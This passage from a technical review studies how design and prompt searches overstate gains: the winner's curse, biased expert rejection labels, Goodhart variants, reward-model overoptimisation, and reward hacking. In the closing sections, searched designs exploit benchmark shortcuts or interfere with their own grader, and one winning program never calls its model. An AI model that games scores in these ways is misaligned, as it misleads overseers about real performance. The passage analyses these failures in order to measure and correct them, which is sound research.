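The model assumes that true gains and errors follow normal distributions. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the separate errors. On average, the candidate with the highest score leads the average candidate by $\kappa_m\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$, where $\kappa_m$ is the expected value of the highest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of this lead is real. The rest is luck, so on a fresh set of items the winner's measured gain is too high by an average of

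$$\kappa_m\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}.$$

The factor $\kappa_m$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If all the candidates are equally good, $s$ is zero and the overstatement is $\kappa_m\tau$. Going from four candidates to sixteen then increases the overstatement by about 70%, and using four times as many items halves it.

This formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. Most loops accept a change only if its measured gain is positive, which makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error of its measured gain is also 5 points. The loop accepts it about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

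### Comparing two designs on the same rejections

The size of $\tau$ depends on the kind of label. Yin and colleagues derived the variance of one design's corrected score, but a search depends on how reliably the labels separate two designs. Neither they nor Hu and Tang give a formula for this. The formula below follows from the uniformity condition, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose two designs answer the same questions, each with $K$ options and one rejected option. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one design is right, and $e$ the share on which both are wrong with different answers. The labels can distinguish the designs only on questions where one of them picks the rejected option and the other does not:

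- If exactly one design is right, the other picks the rejected option with probability $1/(K-1)$.
- If both are wrong with different answers, one of them picks the rejected option with probability $2/(K-1)$.
- If both give the same answer, they get the same score whatever the specialist rejected.

The share of questions that distinguish the designs is therefore $(d+2e)/(K-1)$. On each of these questions, the corrected scores differ by $K-1$, so the average squared difference is $(K-1)(d+2e)$. Subtracting the square of the true gain $g$ gives the variance per question:

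$$V_{\text{comp}}=(K-1)(d+2e)-g^2.$$

With correct answers, the designs' scores differ only when exactly one is right, so

$$V_{\text{ord}}=d-g^2.$$

To get the standard error of the measured difference over $n$ questions, divide the variance by $n$ and take the square root.

Suppose there are 120 four-option questions. Only design A is right on 8% of them, only design B is right on 2%, and both are wrong with different answers on another 5%. Then $d$ is 10%, $e$ is 5%, and A's true accuracy is 6 points higher than B's.

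| | 120 rejections | 120 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that distinguish the designs, on average | 8 | 12 |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Chance that A scores higher | about 80% | about 98% |

With rejections, about five of the eight questions that distinguish the two designs favour A and three favour B. A difference of two or three questions can easily disappear by chance. The designs tie in roughly one comparison in ten, and the 80% figure counts half of those ties as wins for A.

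In this example it takes about 6.2 rejections to match one correct answer. For estimating the accuracy of a single design at 70%, the figure was 3.9. Rejections are worse at comparing designs because of the questions that both designs get wrong. With correct answers, both designs score zero on such a question and it adds no noise. With rejections, one design can lose a point for its wrong answer while the other's wrong answer goes unnoticed. When the true gain is small, the number of rejections that match one correct answer is roughly

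$$(K-1)\left(1+\frac{2e}{d}\right),$$

so the problem is worst for designs that make many different mistakes.

With four options, collecting 120 rejections from the experts takes about 160 replies. The other 40 replies are yes answers, which settle their questions. Adding those settled questions to the comparison, with the best weights, reduces the standard error from 7.0 points to 4.0, so the yes answers provide two thirds of the information about which design is better, though they are only a quarter of the replies.

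The designer could instead use the 160 replies to settle about 71 questions by elimination, which would give a standard error of 3.7 points. Elimination does slightly better here than the one-reply protocol for choosing between two similar designs, although the two were about equally precise for estimating a 70% accuracy.

### The best of sixteen designs

Suppose that sixteen designs are equally good and any two of them disagree at the same rates ($d$ = 10% and $e$ = 5%). The standard error of the difference between two designs is 7.1 points with 120 rejections and 2.9 with 120 correct answers. Each difference contains the separate errors of two designs, so dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives the standard deviation of one design's separate error, which is 5.0 points with rejections and 2.0 with correct answers. On average, the winner's score is too high by 1.77 times this standard deviation, or about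 8.9 points with rejections and 3.6 with correct answers.

If all sixteen designs were 70% accurate, the winner's corrected score would average about 79%. If the designs were scored with correct answers instead, the winner's score would average about 74%. The introductory example gave 77% for scoring with correct answers because it treated the errors as fully independent.

Equally good designs are an extreme case, since the choice between them doesn't matter. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and the disagreement rates stay the same, the model gives the following averages:

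| Sixteen designs, 120 questions | Rejections | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead over the average design | 10.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Part of the lead that is real | 2.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Part that is luck | 7.6 points | 2.0 points |

Choosing by true accuracy would give a design 5.3 points better than average. The search with correct answers gets most of that gain, and the search with rejections gets about half. But the search with rejections has the larger lead in its own scores, so comparing the two searches by those scores would favor the wrong one.

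The overstatement grows slowly as the number of designs increases. For thirty equally good designs, the factor is about 2.04, so the overstatement with rejections would be about 10 points.

### Experiments with prompt rewriting

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. They scored answers against correct labels and did not search over whole agent programs, so applying their results to weak expert feedback is an inference.

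The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types; Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories; and GSM8K. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction. In every round, the loop gave the model the current instruction and four mistakes, and the model wrote four new versions. The loop kept the highest-scoring version if it beat the current one, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Each loop ran for 20 rounds and used the same search set throughout.

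Some loops also tested every new version on 600 held-out items, which shows how many were real improvements. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence instruction. Across the tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. These results changed little when a stronger model wrote the instructions.

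When good proposals are this rare, many that look good are lucky. In a simulated selection with 16 items, the winning version's true lead over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The model predicted this fraction well, with an average error of 0.06 for normally distributed gains and 0.03 for the observed distribution, though its inputs came from the same data.

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, after writing down their hypotheses and design. They compared search sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, with eight runs for each size and setting. The model read mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger search set improved only the scoring. The table shows, in percentage points, the inflation (the final instruction's score on the search set minus its held-out accuracy) and the true gain on held-out items.

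| Model and task | Inflation: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | True gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items gained an average of 12.5 points on the search set, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

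Adding items to the search set improved the final instruction only on TREC, where there were large gains to find. It didn't help on Banking77 because labels can only help a search choose among the instructions the model proposes, and the model wasn't proposing better ones.

### Reusing the search set

The formula for the overstatement assumes fresh items in every round. Hu and Tang checked it on changes that loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier decision had used the search set. With 16 items, these changes looked 9.1 points better than they were, and the formula gave 9.0. With 64 items, the overstatement was 3.2 points, and the formula gave 3.8. These figures are close partly because errors cancel out, since the formula was off by as much as 6 points in individual settings.

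In later rounds, the items are no longer fresh. Suppose the current design's score is 10 points too high by luck. A new design that is truly 4 points better then needs at least 6 points of luck to replace it, unless it shares some of the current design's luck. Hu and Tang call this hidden threshold lock-in. It may protect the loop from harmful changes, but it can also keep a lucky design in place.

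The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 items, later changes looked 5.2 points better than they were, about half the inflation the model would predict on fresh items. Each change still added to the total inflation, which, measured relative to the starting instruction, averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points from round 11 onwards.

Drawing new items every round did worse than reusing them in the one setting tested, with three runs on TREC. The loop accepted 33 changes with new items and 16 with reused ones. Of those changes, 39% were harmful with new items, compared with 25% with reused ones, and the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The difference in harmful changes could easily be chance, and other details of the experiment may have affected the result. Still, new items give harmful proposals another chance to score well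 by luck every round, and they would be expensive if specialists had to label them.

### Two prompt optimisers

Meta Agent Search and AFlow choose from a collection of designs at the end, instead of keeping a single current design. Hu and Tang tested two existing prompt optimisers that work more like this. GEPA builds a pool of prompts by reflecting on mistakes and returns the one that scores best on a reused set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts.

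| Optimiser and task | 16 items: measured gain | 16 items: true gain | 256 items: measured gain | 256 items: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures come from the point where each run had used 1,000 evaluations. GEPA's scores on 16 items were far too high, but the prompts it found were about as good as those it found with 256 items. Smaller sets let it try many more prompts for the same number of evaluations. When the runs continued to 2,250 evaluations, the pool contained 91 prompts when GEPA used 16 items and 9 when it used 256, and larger sets still did not produce larger true gains.

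MIPROv2 used nearly the same list of instructions in both cases, so its results show the effect of better scoring more directly. On TREC, the larger set doubled the true gain.

A project that relies on experts resembles MIPROv2 more than GEPA in this respect, because using fewer labels would save the experts' time but wouldn't make it much easier to try more designs.

The overstatement was especially misleading when the starting point was already good. Starting from a prompt it had optimised earlier, GEPA with 16 items appeared to gain 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

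The model also underestimated the overstatement for GEPA. Where it was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA uses the same set to decide which prompts enter the pool. AFlow likewise develops new designs from earlier high-scoring ones, so the estimate of 8.9 points for sixteen designs could be too low for such a search.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

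If many accepted changes are lucky, a loop could demand stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- McNemar's test is a significance test that looks only at items where exactly one of the two versions is right.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current one on the other half.
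- A Bayesian rule reduces each measured gain according to what pilot runs showed about typical changes, and accepts the best candidate if its gain is still positive.

These rules helped with isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28, mainly because the Bayesian rule accepted changes only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for the greedy rule.

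None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, loops using the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy ones (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. On TREC, McNemar's test lowered the score by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected most of the real improvements along with the lucky ones.

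A significance test would probably do just as much harm with 120 rejections. In the earlier example, the two designs differ on only eight questions on average. With eight such questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires the new design to win at least seven. A design that is truly 6 points better would do so only about one time in six.

Greedy choice is therefore a reasonable way to run the search, as long as nobody treats the winning score as an estimate of accuracy.

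### Correcting the reported gain

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the model above, this means keeping the fraction $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average design. The designer can estimate $\tau$ from the labels by counting the questions on which exactly one of two designs picks the rejected option. With eight such questions out of 120 and four options, $\tau$ is about 5 points. If the designs' corrected scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a true standard deviation $s$ of about 3 points. A 10-point lead then shrinks to 2.6 points.

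This adjustment works better on average than in any particular search. Hu and Tang tried it on 151 runs with 16 items, where the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. Shrinking the measured gain from each accepted change reduced the average overstatement to 0.7 points, but the averages for individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high. The adjustment removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real. It removed too little on Banking77 and GSM8K because it can't detect the shared error that builds up on a reused set.

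Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection removed the average bias from the estimates and reduced their typical error (the root-mean-square error) from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still nearly as large as the average gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take an estimated few hundred items. A search based on expert feedback would therefore need to set aside fresh labels for the final check.

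### From correct answers to rejections

The winner's curse applies to any noisy score, including one based on rejections. At the disagreement rates in the example above, the 88 four-option rejections that Yin and colleagues used for GPQA would compare two designs about as well as 14 correct answers. The 120 five-option rejections in each of their other searches would do about as well as 15. Their searches may therefore resemble the loops with 16 items more than those with 64 or 256.

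If so, the winning designs' scores on the search set were probably much too high. Yin and colleagues measured their published accuracies on separate test questions, which avoids this bias except in the choice between the raw and corrected variants. But noise would still have made the search less likely to return the best design it had found.

The size of the effect for agent systems is uncertain. Whole programs may differ in quality more than rewritten prompts do, which would make the best one easier to identify. But they may also disagree on more questions, and programs that call a model several times can vary more from run to run, both of which add noise. Hu and Tang did not test agent or coding tasks, and no published experiment appears to have measured inflation in a search guided by rejections. Hu and Tang's model also assumes that errors average to zero for every design, which would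 be false if specialists tended to reject particular wrong options.

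## When expert feedback is wrong in a pattern

Collecting more labels reduces chance error, because lucky and unlucky draws average out, but it does not reduce an error that goes the same way on average. For a design with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, the standard error of the corrected score is 5.2 points with 300 rejections and 0.5 points with 30,000. If the experts' mistakes lower the score by 9 points, the larger set gives a more precise estimate that is still about 9 points too low.

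### Experts who sometimes reject the right answer

Yin and colleagues assume in their formulas that no rejection is mistaken. The formula below drops that assumption. It follows from their definitions but does not appear in their paper, and the numbers that go with it are invented.

Suppose a share $h$ of the complementary labels rule out the correct option, independently of the item and the design, and the rest fall evenly on the wrong options. A correct answer then matches the rejected option with probability $h$, and a wrong answer matches it with probability $(1-h)/(K-1)$. The expected raw score is

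$$\mathbb{E}[q]=1-Ah-(1-A)\,\frac{1-h}{K-1},$$

so the corrected score averages

$$(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[q]-(K-2)=A+h(1-KA).$$

With four options and $h$ = 5%, a design with 70% accuracy scores 61% and a perfect design scores 85%. The gap between any two designs is multiplied by $1-Kh$, here 0.8, so the designs keep their order while $h$ is below $1/K$. When $h$ equals $1/K$, the experts are rejecting options at random and the score contains no information. Above that point the order reverses, but under the specialist protocol this would happen only if specialists rejected cases from their own field more often than other cases.

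The shrinking gaps cause problems well before that point, because the noise does not shrink with them. With 16 options and $h$ = 5%, only a fifth of each gap remains. A designer who knows $h$ can recover the accuracy by subtracting $h$ from the corrected score and dividing by $1-Kh$, but the division magnifies the noise along with the gaps.

### How the worse design can win

Experts who consistently reject some wrong options more than others can do more damage than experts who make occasional mistakes. In another invented example, each question has four options, and experts never rule out the most tempting wrong one but reject the other two equally often. Design A is right on 60% of questions and picks the tempting option whenever it is wrong. Design B is right on 70% and spreads its errors evenly across the three wrong options.

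| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Picks the rejected option | 0% | 10% |
| Raw score | 100% | 90% |
| Corrected score | 100% | 70% |

More labels make this worse. With 20 rejections, B has a 12% chance of avoiding every rejected option and tying with A. With 120 rejections, A is almost certain to win.

If $m$ is the probability that a design's wrong answer is the rejected option, its corrected score averages $1-(K-1)(1-A)\,m$. The uniformity condition is meant to make $m$ equal $1/(K-1)$ for every design, so that only better accuracy can raise the score. If the condition fails, a design can also score higher by making mistakes that the experts rarely reject, and the search will favour designs that do. For example, a program might discard the implausible options and then choose between the two that are left. Its remaining mistakes would nearly all be tempting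 ones, so its score would rise even if its accuracy didn't. This could happen even if the meta agent knew nothing about the experts.

The pattern does not have to be extreme for A to overtake B. Under the uniformity condition, experts reject the tempting option a third of the time, and A scores higher than B once that rate falls below a quarter. B's errors are spread evenly, so it scores 70% however often experts reject that option.

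### Where such patterns come from

The specialist protocol doesn't let experts choose which option to reject, and Yin and colleagues argue that it substantially reduces the potential for bias. But it doesn't control how the experts reply, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased answers, unsure experts and overlapping fields could cause problems in practice.

Experts who decline to answer when unsure could produce the pattern in the example. If an abstract about epilepsy describes patients who faint, a cardiologist may hesitate to rule out heart disease, while an oncologist rules out cancer at once. If the hesitant experts decline, most of the remaining rejections are of implausible options. Assuming the other specialists always answer, design A overtakes B once the specialist for the tempting option declines more than a third of the time. Requiring an answer may not help, because the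 cardiologist might say yes. Heart disease would then be recorded as the answer, and A would get credit for choosing it.

Experts' mistakes cluster on items where their fields overlap. A neurologist and a cardiologist might both claim a paper on stroke, or each might leave it to the other, and then one of them rules out the correct category. The formula for $h$ assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the item, so it does not cover this case. Designs that handle these overlapping items well would lose the most score.

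Some cases fall outside every specialist's field, so every option on the list is wrong and every specialist correctly says no. A design that picks an option anyway matches the rejected one only one time in $K$, so with four options its corrected score on these cases averages 25%. The correct reply, "none of these", would score 0 under the rule for invalid answers described earlier, so the search would reward guessing.

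Forcing an open-ended question into a list of options can create such cases. In the earlier example of a failing software service, the fault may lie in how two components interact, and each team may honestly report that its own component works as specified. Teams may also be too quick to rule out their own work as the cause. Yin and colleagues accept that complementary labels may be ill-defined when a problem is hard to divide into options.

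### What human annotators did

*CLImage* offers some evidence on how people reject options, although its annotators were crowd workers, not specialists. Each worker saw an everyday image with four labels drawn at random from 10 or 20 classes and picked one that did not apply. Three workers labelled each image.

Between 2.8% and 5.2% of their rejections were mistaken. Even a worker who picked at random would be wrong only 10% of the time with 10 classes and 5% with 20. The last two columns of the table apply the formula for $h$ to the reported error rates.

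| Dataset | Classes | Mistaken rejections | Share of each gap that remains | Score of a design with 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 10 | 3.93% | 61% | 46% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 10 | 5.19% | 48% | 39% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 20 | 2.80% | 44% | 34% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 20 | 3.21% | 36% | 28% |

The labels that workers rejected also depended on the correct class. For pictures of vehicles they tended to rule out animals, and they rejected easily recognised classes such as "pizza" more often than less familiar ones such as "cardigan". A classifier that confused cars with trucks would therefore rarely pick a rejected label. This resembles the pattern that lets the worse design win, but these workers could choose among four labels, unlike a specialist who answers about only one option.

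Image classifiers trained on the human labels were much less accurate than those trained on synthetic ones. On the 10-class CIFAR images, the best method reached 64% accuracy with uniform, error-free rejections and 38% with human ones. The gap closed as the researchers removed mistaken labels, so they attribute it mainly to those mistakes. The pattern in the rejections made overfitting worse but had little effect on the best accuracy. A pattern could still do harm in a design search, because the experiment did not compare classifiers whose errors fell on different options.

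In a model selection test that comes closer to a design search, the researchers chose among five learning rates using either rejections or the same number of ordinary labels. Choosing by human rejections lowered test accuracy by up to about 5 points. But with uniform, error-free rejections, the drop reached 12 points for one method, so human mistakes are probably not the main cause.

### What corrections can repair

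Yin and colleagues mention existing methods for biased, noisy and multiple complementary labels as possible extensions, but they did not test them. Methods for biased labels usually rely on a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{jk}$ is the probability that the expert rejects option $k$ when option $j$ is correct. If $T$ is known and has an inverse, a designer can estimate accuracy without bias by averaging

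$$\left(T^{-1}\right)_{\bar y,\hat y}$$

over the items, where $\bar y$ is the rejected option and $\hat y$ is the design's answer. *CLImage* gives the equivalent formula for the error rate. Under the uniformity condition, this average is the usual corrected score. The diagonal of $T$ holds the rates of mistaken rejections, so the same formula corrects for those too.

Someone has to estimate $T$, normally from items with known answers. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often assume they have two to five such items per class. That seems too few to measure how often rejections are mistaken. If 5% are, five items will contain no mistaken rejection 77% of the time.

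The method also assumes that the pattern depends only on the correct class. In the example with designs A and B, the tempting option could differ from question to question. If the options are also in random order, each wrong position is equally likely to be rejected, so $T$ is uniform, the correction changes nothing, and A still wins. For the score to be unbiased, the rejected option must also be independent of the design's answer, given the correct option. The specialist protocol ensures this only if every specialist replies and is correct.

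The assumption is more plausible for fixed categories such as medical specialties. In *CLImage*, replacing the human labels with random draws from their transition matrix barely changed the accuracy of the trained classifiers. Giving one training method the true matrix raised its accuracy on CLCIFAR20 from 8% to 20%, though that matrix was computed from the correct labels for the whole training set.

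Methods for noisy labels did not transfer well to human mistakes. On 10-class images, one loss function designed to tolerate noise reached 41% accuracy with randomly generated mistakes and scored 23 points lower on the human labels.

Collecting several rejections per item helped more. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 39% with one human label per image to 50% with three. In a design search, several replies on the same item can also reveal contradictions. If every specialist says no, either someone is wrong or the answer is not on the list. But experts who share a misconception would not contradict each other.

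If the yes answers from the specialist protocol are reliable, they provide another check. Suppose specialists answer one query on each of 240 questions in the example with designs A and B. On average, this gives 60 yes answers, which serve as ordinary labels, along with 120 rejections and 60 refusals from specialists on the tempting option. A gets 36 of the 60 labeled questions right, or 60%, although its corrected score is 100%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. B gets 42 right, or 70%, which matches its corrected score.

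Combining the two kinds of label would hide this warning. The inverse-variance average gives all the weight to A's corrected score, because that score's estimated variance is zero. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 74% for A and 70% for B, so A, the worse design, still scores higher. Comparing the two scores before combining them is worthwhile.

A known bias can be useful. Mai and colleagues grouped similar images and restricted the rejections in each group to four candidate labels, so that each rejection gave more information about the class. A vision-language model supplied the labels. Accuracy on a 100-class image set rose from 6% with the original method for uniform labels to 46%. These results are for training classifiers, but they suggest that a bias does the most harm when nobody has measured it.

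### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. The examples here apply them to design search.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, and selection favours the difference too | The winning design was lucky in its labels |
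| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | An LLM judge is reliable on ordinary answers but not on the strange ones a long search produces |
| Causal | Proxy and goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | A design discards implausible options and so avoids rejections without becoming more accurate |
| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A program interferes with its own scoring |

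The categories overlap, and a designer may see several at once, but telling them apart is useful because they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest to beat, with Bayesian methods, as in adjusting for the winner's curse. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy may work well until they occur.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that Manheim and Garrabrant did not fully formalise the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. A score that is nearly right for most designs can therefore be dangerous if it is badly wrong for a few, because a long search tends to find those few.

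### Reward models and overoptimisation

Much of the evidence on how proxies fail when they are optimised comes from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

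They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original ones. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

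where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the formula puts the peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, more optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but would not make the gold score fall.

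Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when a model grades answers against a list of criteria. In a medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows a gold rating falling while the proxy's rating rises, but cautions that this does not establish that people would see a decline in quality.

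Researchers disagree about whether a decline is inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes initial improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-$n$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that research on the same kind of method found several possible curves, including steady improvement and immediate decline. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount causes no decline, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The shape of the curve therefore depends on which answers the proxy overrates.

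Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the law. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $D$, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,D\}}.$$

In its simplest form, this means that increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the predicted dependence on $M$ well, although plain $\log M$ fits nearly as well. The trend also held when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels. Unlike random noise, errors from a blind spot that experts share do not average out.

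### How far the comparison with agent search holds

Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to choosing among random candidates using noisy comparisons, which is close to what a design search does when it returns its best-scoring design. But the search applies much less optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of sixteen candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8 by the formula Gao and colleagues use for best-of-$n$, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and their experiments went up to about 10. The figure of 1.8 probably understates the pressure in a search, because later designs build on earlier winners.

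Rejections also differ from the scores of a reward model, which may misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. Extremal failures arise this way. A specialist's statement that an abstract is not about heart disease is just as true however unusual the design is. The main danger with rejections is therefore that the search shifts a design's mistakes to options the experts rarely reject. The reward-model curves apply more closely when an LLM judge or a trained predictor supplies the score.

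Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's preferences as correct by definition in their experiments. They acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which is the kind of error that matters most when experts are wrong in a pattern.

Developers usually limit overoptimisation by restricting how far reinforcement learning moves a model's outputs, but this is also harder to apply to agent programs. Restricting the size of an edit is not equivalent because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour substantially while a long addition changes almost nothing. An agent program may also gain new tools or permissions, and Wahi recommends reporting such changes as part of the intervention. Nobody appears to have published a curve of true accuracy against search length for designs selected by expert rejections, so it is unclear when, or whether,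 such a search would start to lower true accuracy.

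## When designs exploit the test items or the scorer

Even when every label is right, a search can return a design that scores well for the wrong reason. The design may take a shortcut by exploiting a pattern in the test items, such as an answer option that always happens to be correct. Its answers are right, but the pattern may not hold in the cases the designer cares about. A design can also interfere with the scoring, for instance by altering the program that grades it, so that its score no longer depends on how many answers are right.

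A designer can address shortcuts by changing the items or what earns points, and interference by restricting what a design can access. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly divides reward hacking into flawed rewards and gaps in the test environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. For example, a program might return output that the grader misreads, without altering the grader.

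### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to find out how much of a search's gain comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computation. An AI agent carries out the analysis, and a person reviews how it matches the computation and removes the shortcuts. The method has five steps:

1. Compare the scores of the starting design $c_0$ and the winner $\hat c$ on the search set. If the gain is not statistically significant, stop.
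2. Build a scaled baseline, $c_0^{\text{scale}}$, which is the starting design with as much computation as the winner uses. If the winner calls the executor model ten times as often, the starting design might run ten times and take a majority vote.
3. Look for shortcuts in the winner's code, prompts and logs. Some replace the model's work, such as constant answers and lookup tables. Others rely on quirks of the benchmark, such as a threshold fitted to its statistics.
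4. Build a neutralised copy of the winner, $\hat c^{\text{neutral}}$, by making the smallest change that disables each shortcut.
5. Score both new versions on the search set and divide the gain:

$$O=\hat f(\hat c)-\hat f(\hat c^{\text{neutral}}),\qquad T=\hat f(c_0^{\text{scale}})-\hat f(c_0),\qquad G=\hat f(\hat c^{\text{neutral}})-\hat f(c_0^{\text{scale}}).$$

The whole gain is the sum of three parts. The overfitting part, $O$, disappears when the shortcuts are removed. The second part, $T$, comes from extra computation alone, and $G$ is the remainder.

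In one search on SWE-bench, the winning design solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting design (task counts here are calculated from the published percentages). The winning design warned the executor model when a repair added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful repairs in the search set were usually short. With that warning disabled, it solved 3 fewer tasks. It also made 44% more model calls, and the starting design solved 3 more tasks when given three attempts at each instead of two. The remaining 7 came from changes such as telling the model when an edit had not modified any file, which should help with other software too.

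### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of benchmark, executor model and search method. Of the three search methods, Meta-Harness rewrites code, SkillOpt edits only an instruction document, and AHE edits prompts, tools and memory. The gain was significant in 21 settings. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of it and extra computation for 14%, with the remaining 32% explained by neither.

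The table breaks these averages down by benchmark. LiveMath has multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics, and CREATE rewards large pools of good, varied answers.

| Benchmark | Settings with significant gains | Shortcuts | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
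| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, the average for shortcuts would be 44%.

All five Meta-Harness searches on ALFWorld reached 100% on the search set. One of them produced the program described in the introduction, which never calls its executor model. The starting design solved none of the games, so the gain was 100 points, all of which the analysis attributed to shortcuts. A search with a slightly larger executor model also ended with a program that makes no model calls.

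On CREATE, one winning design made 20 model calls per question. With the same computation, the starting design recovered 49% of the winner's gain, and with a different executor model it beat the winner. Extra calls may be worthwhile, but a designer can add them without running a search.

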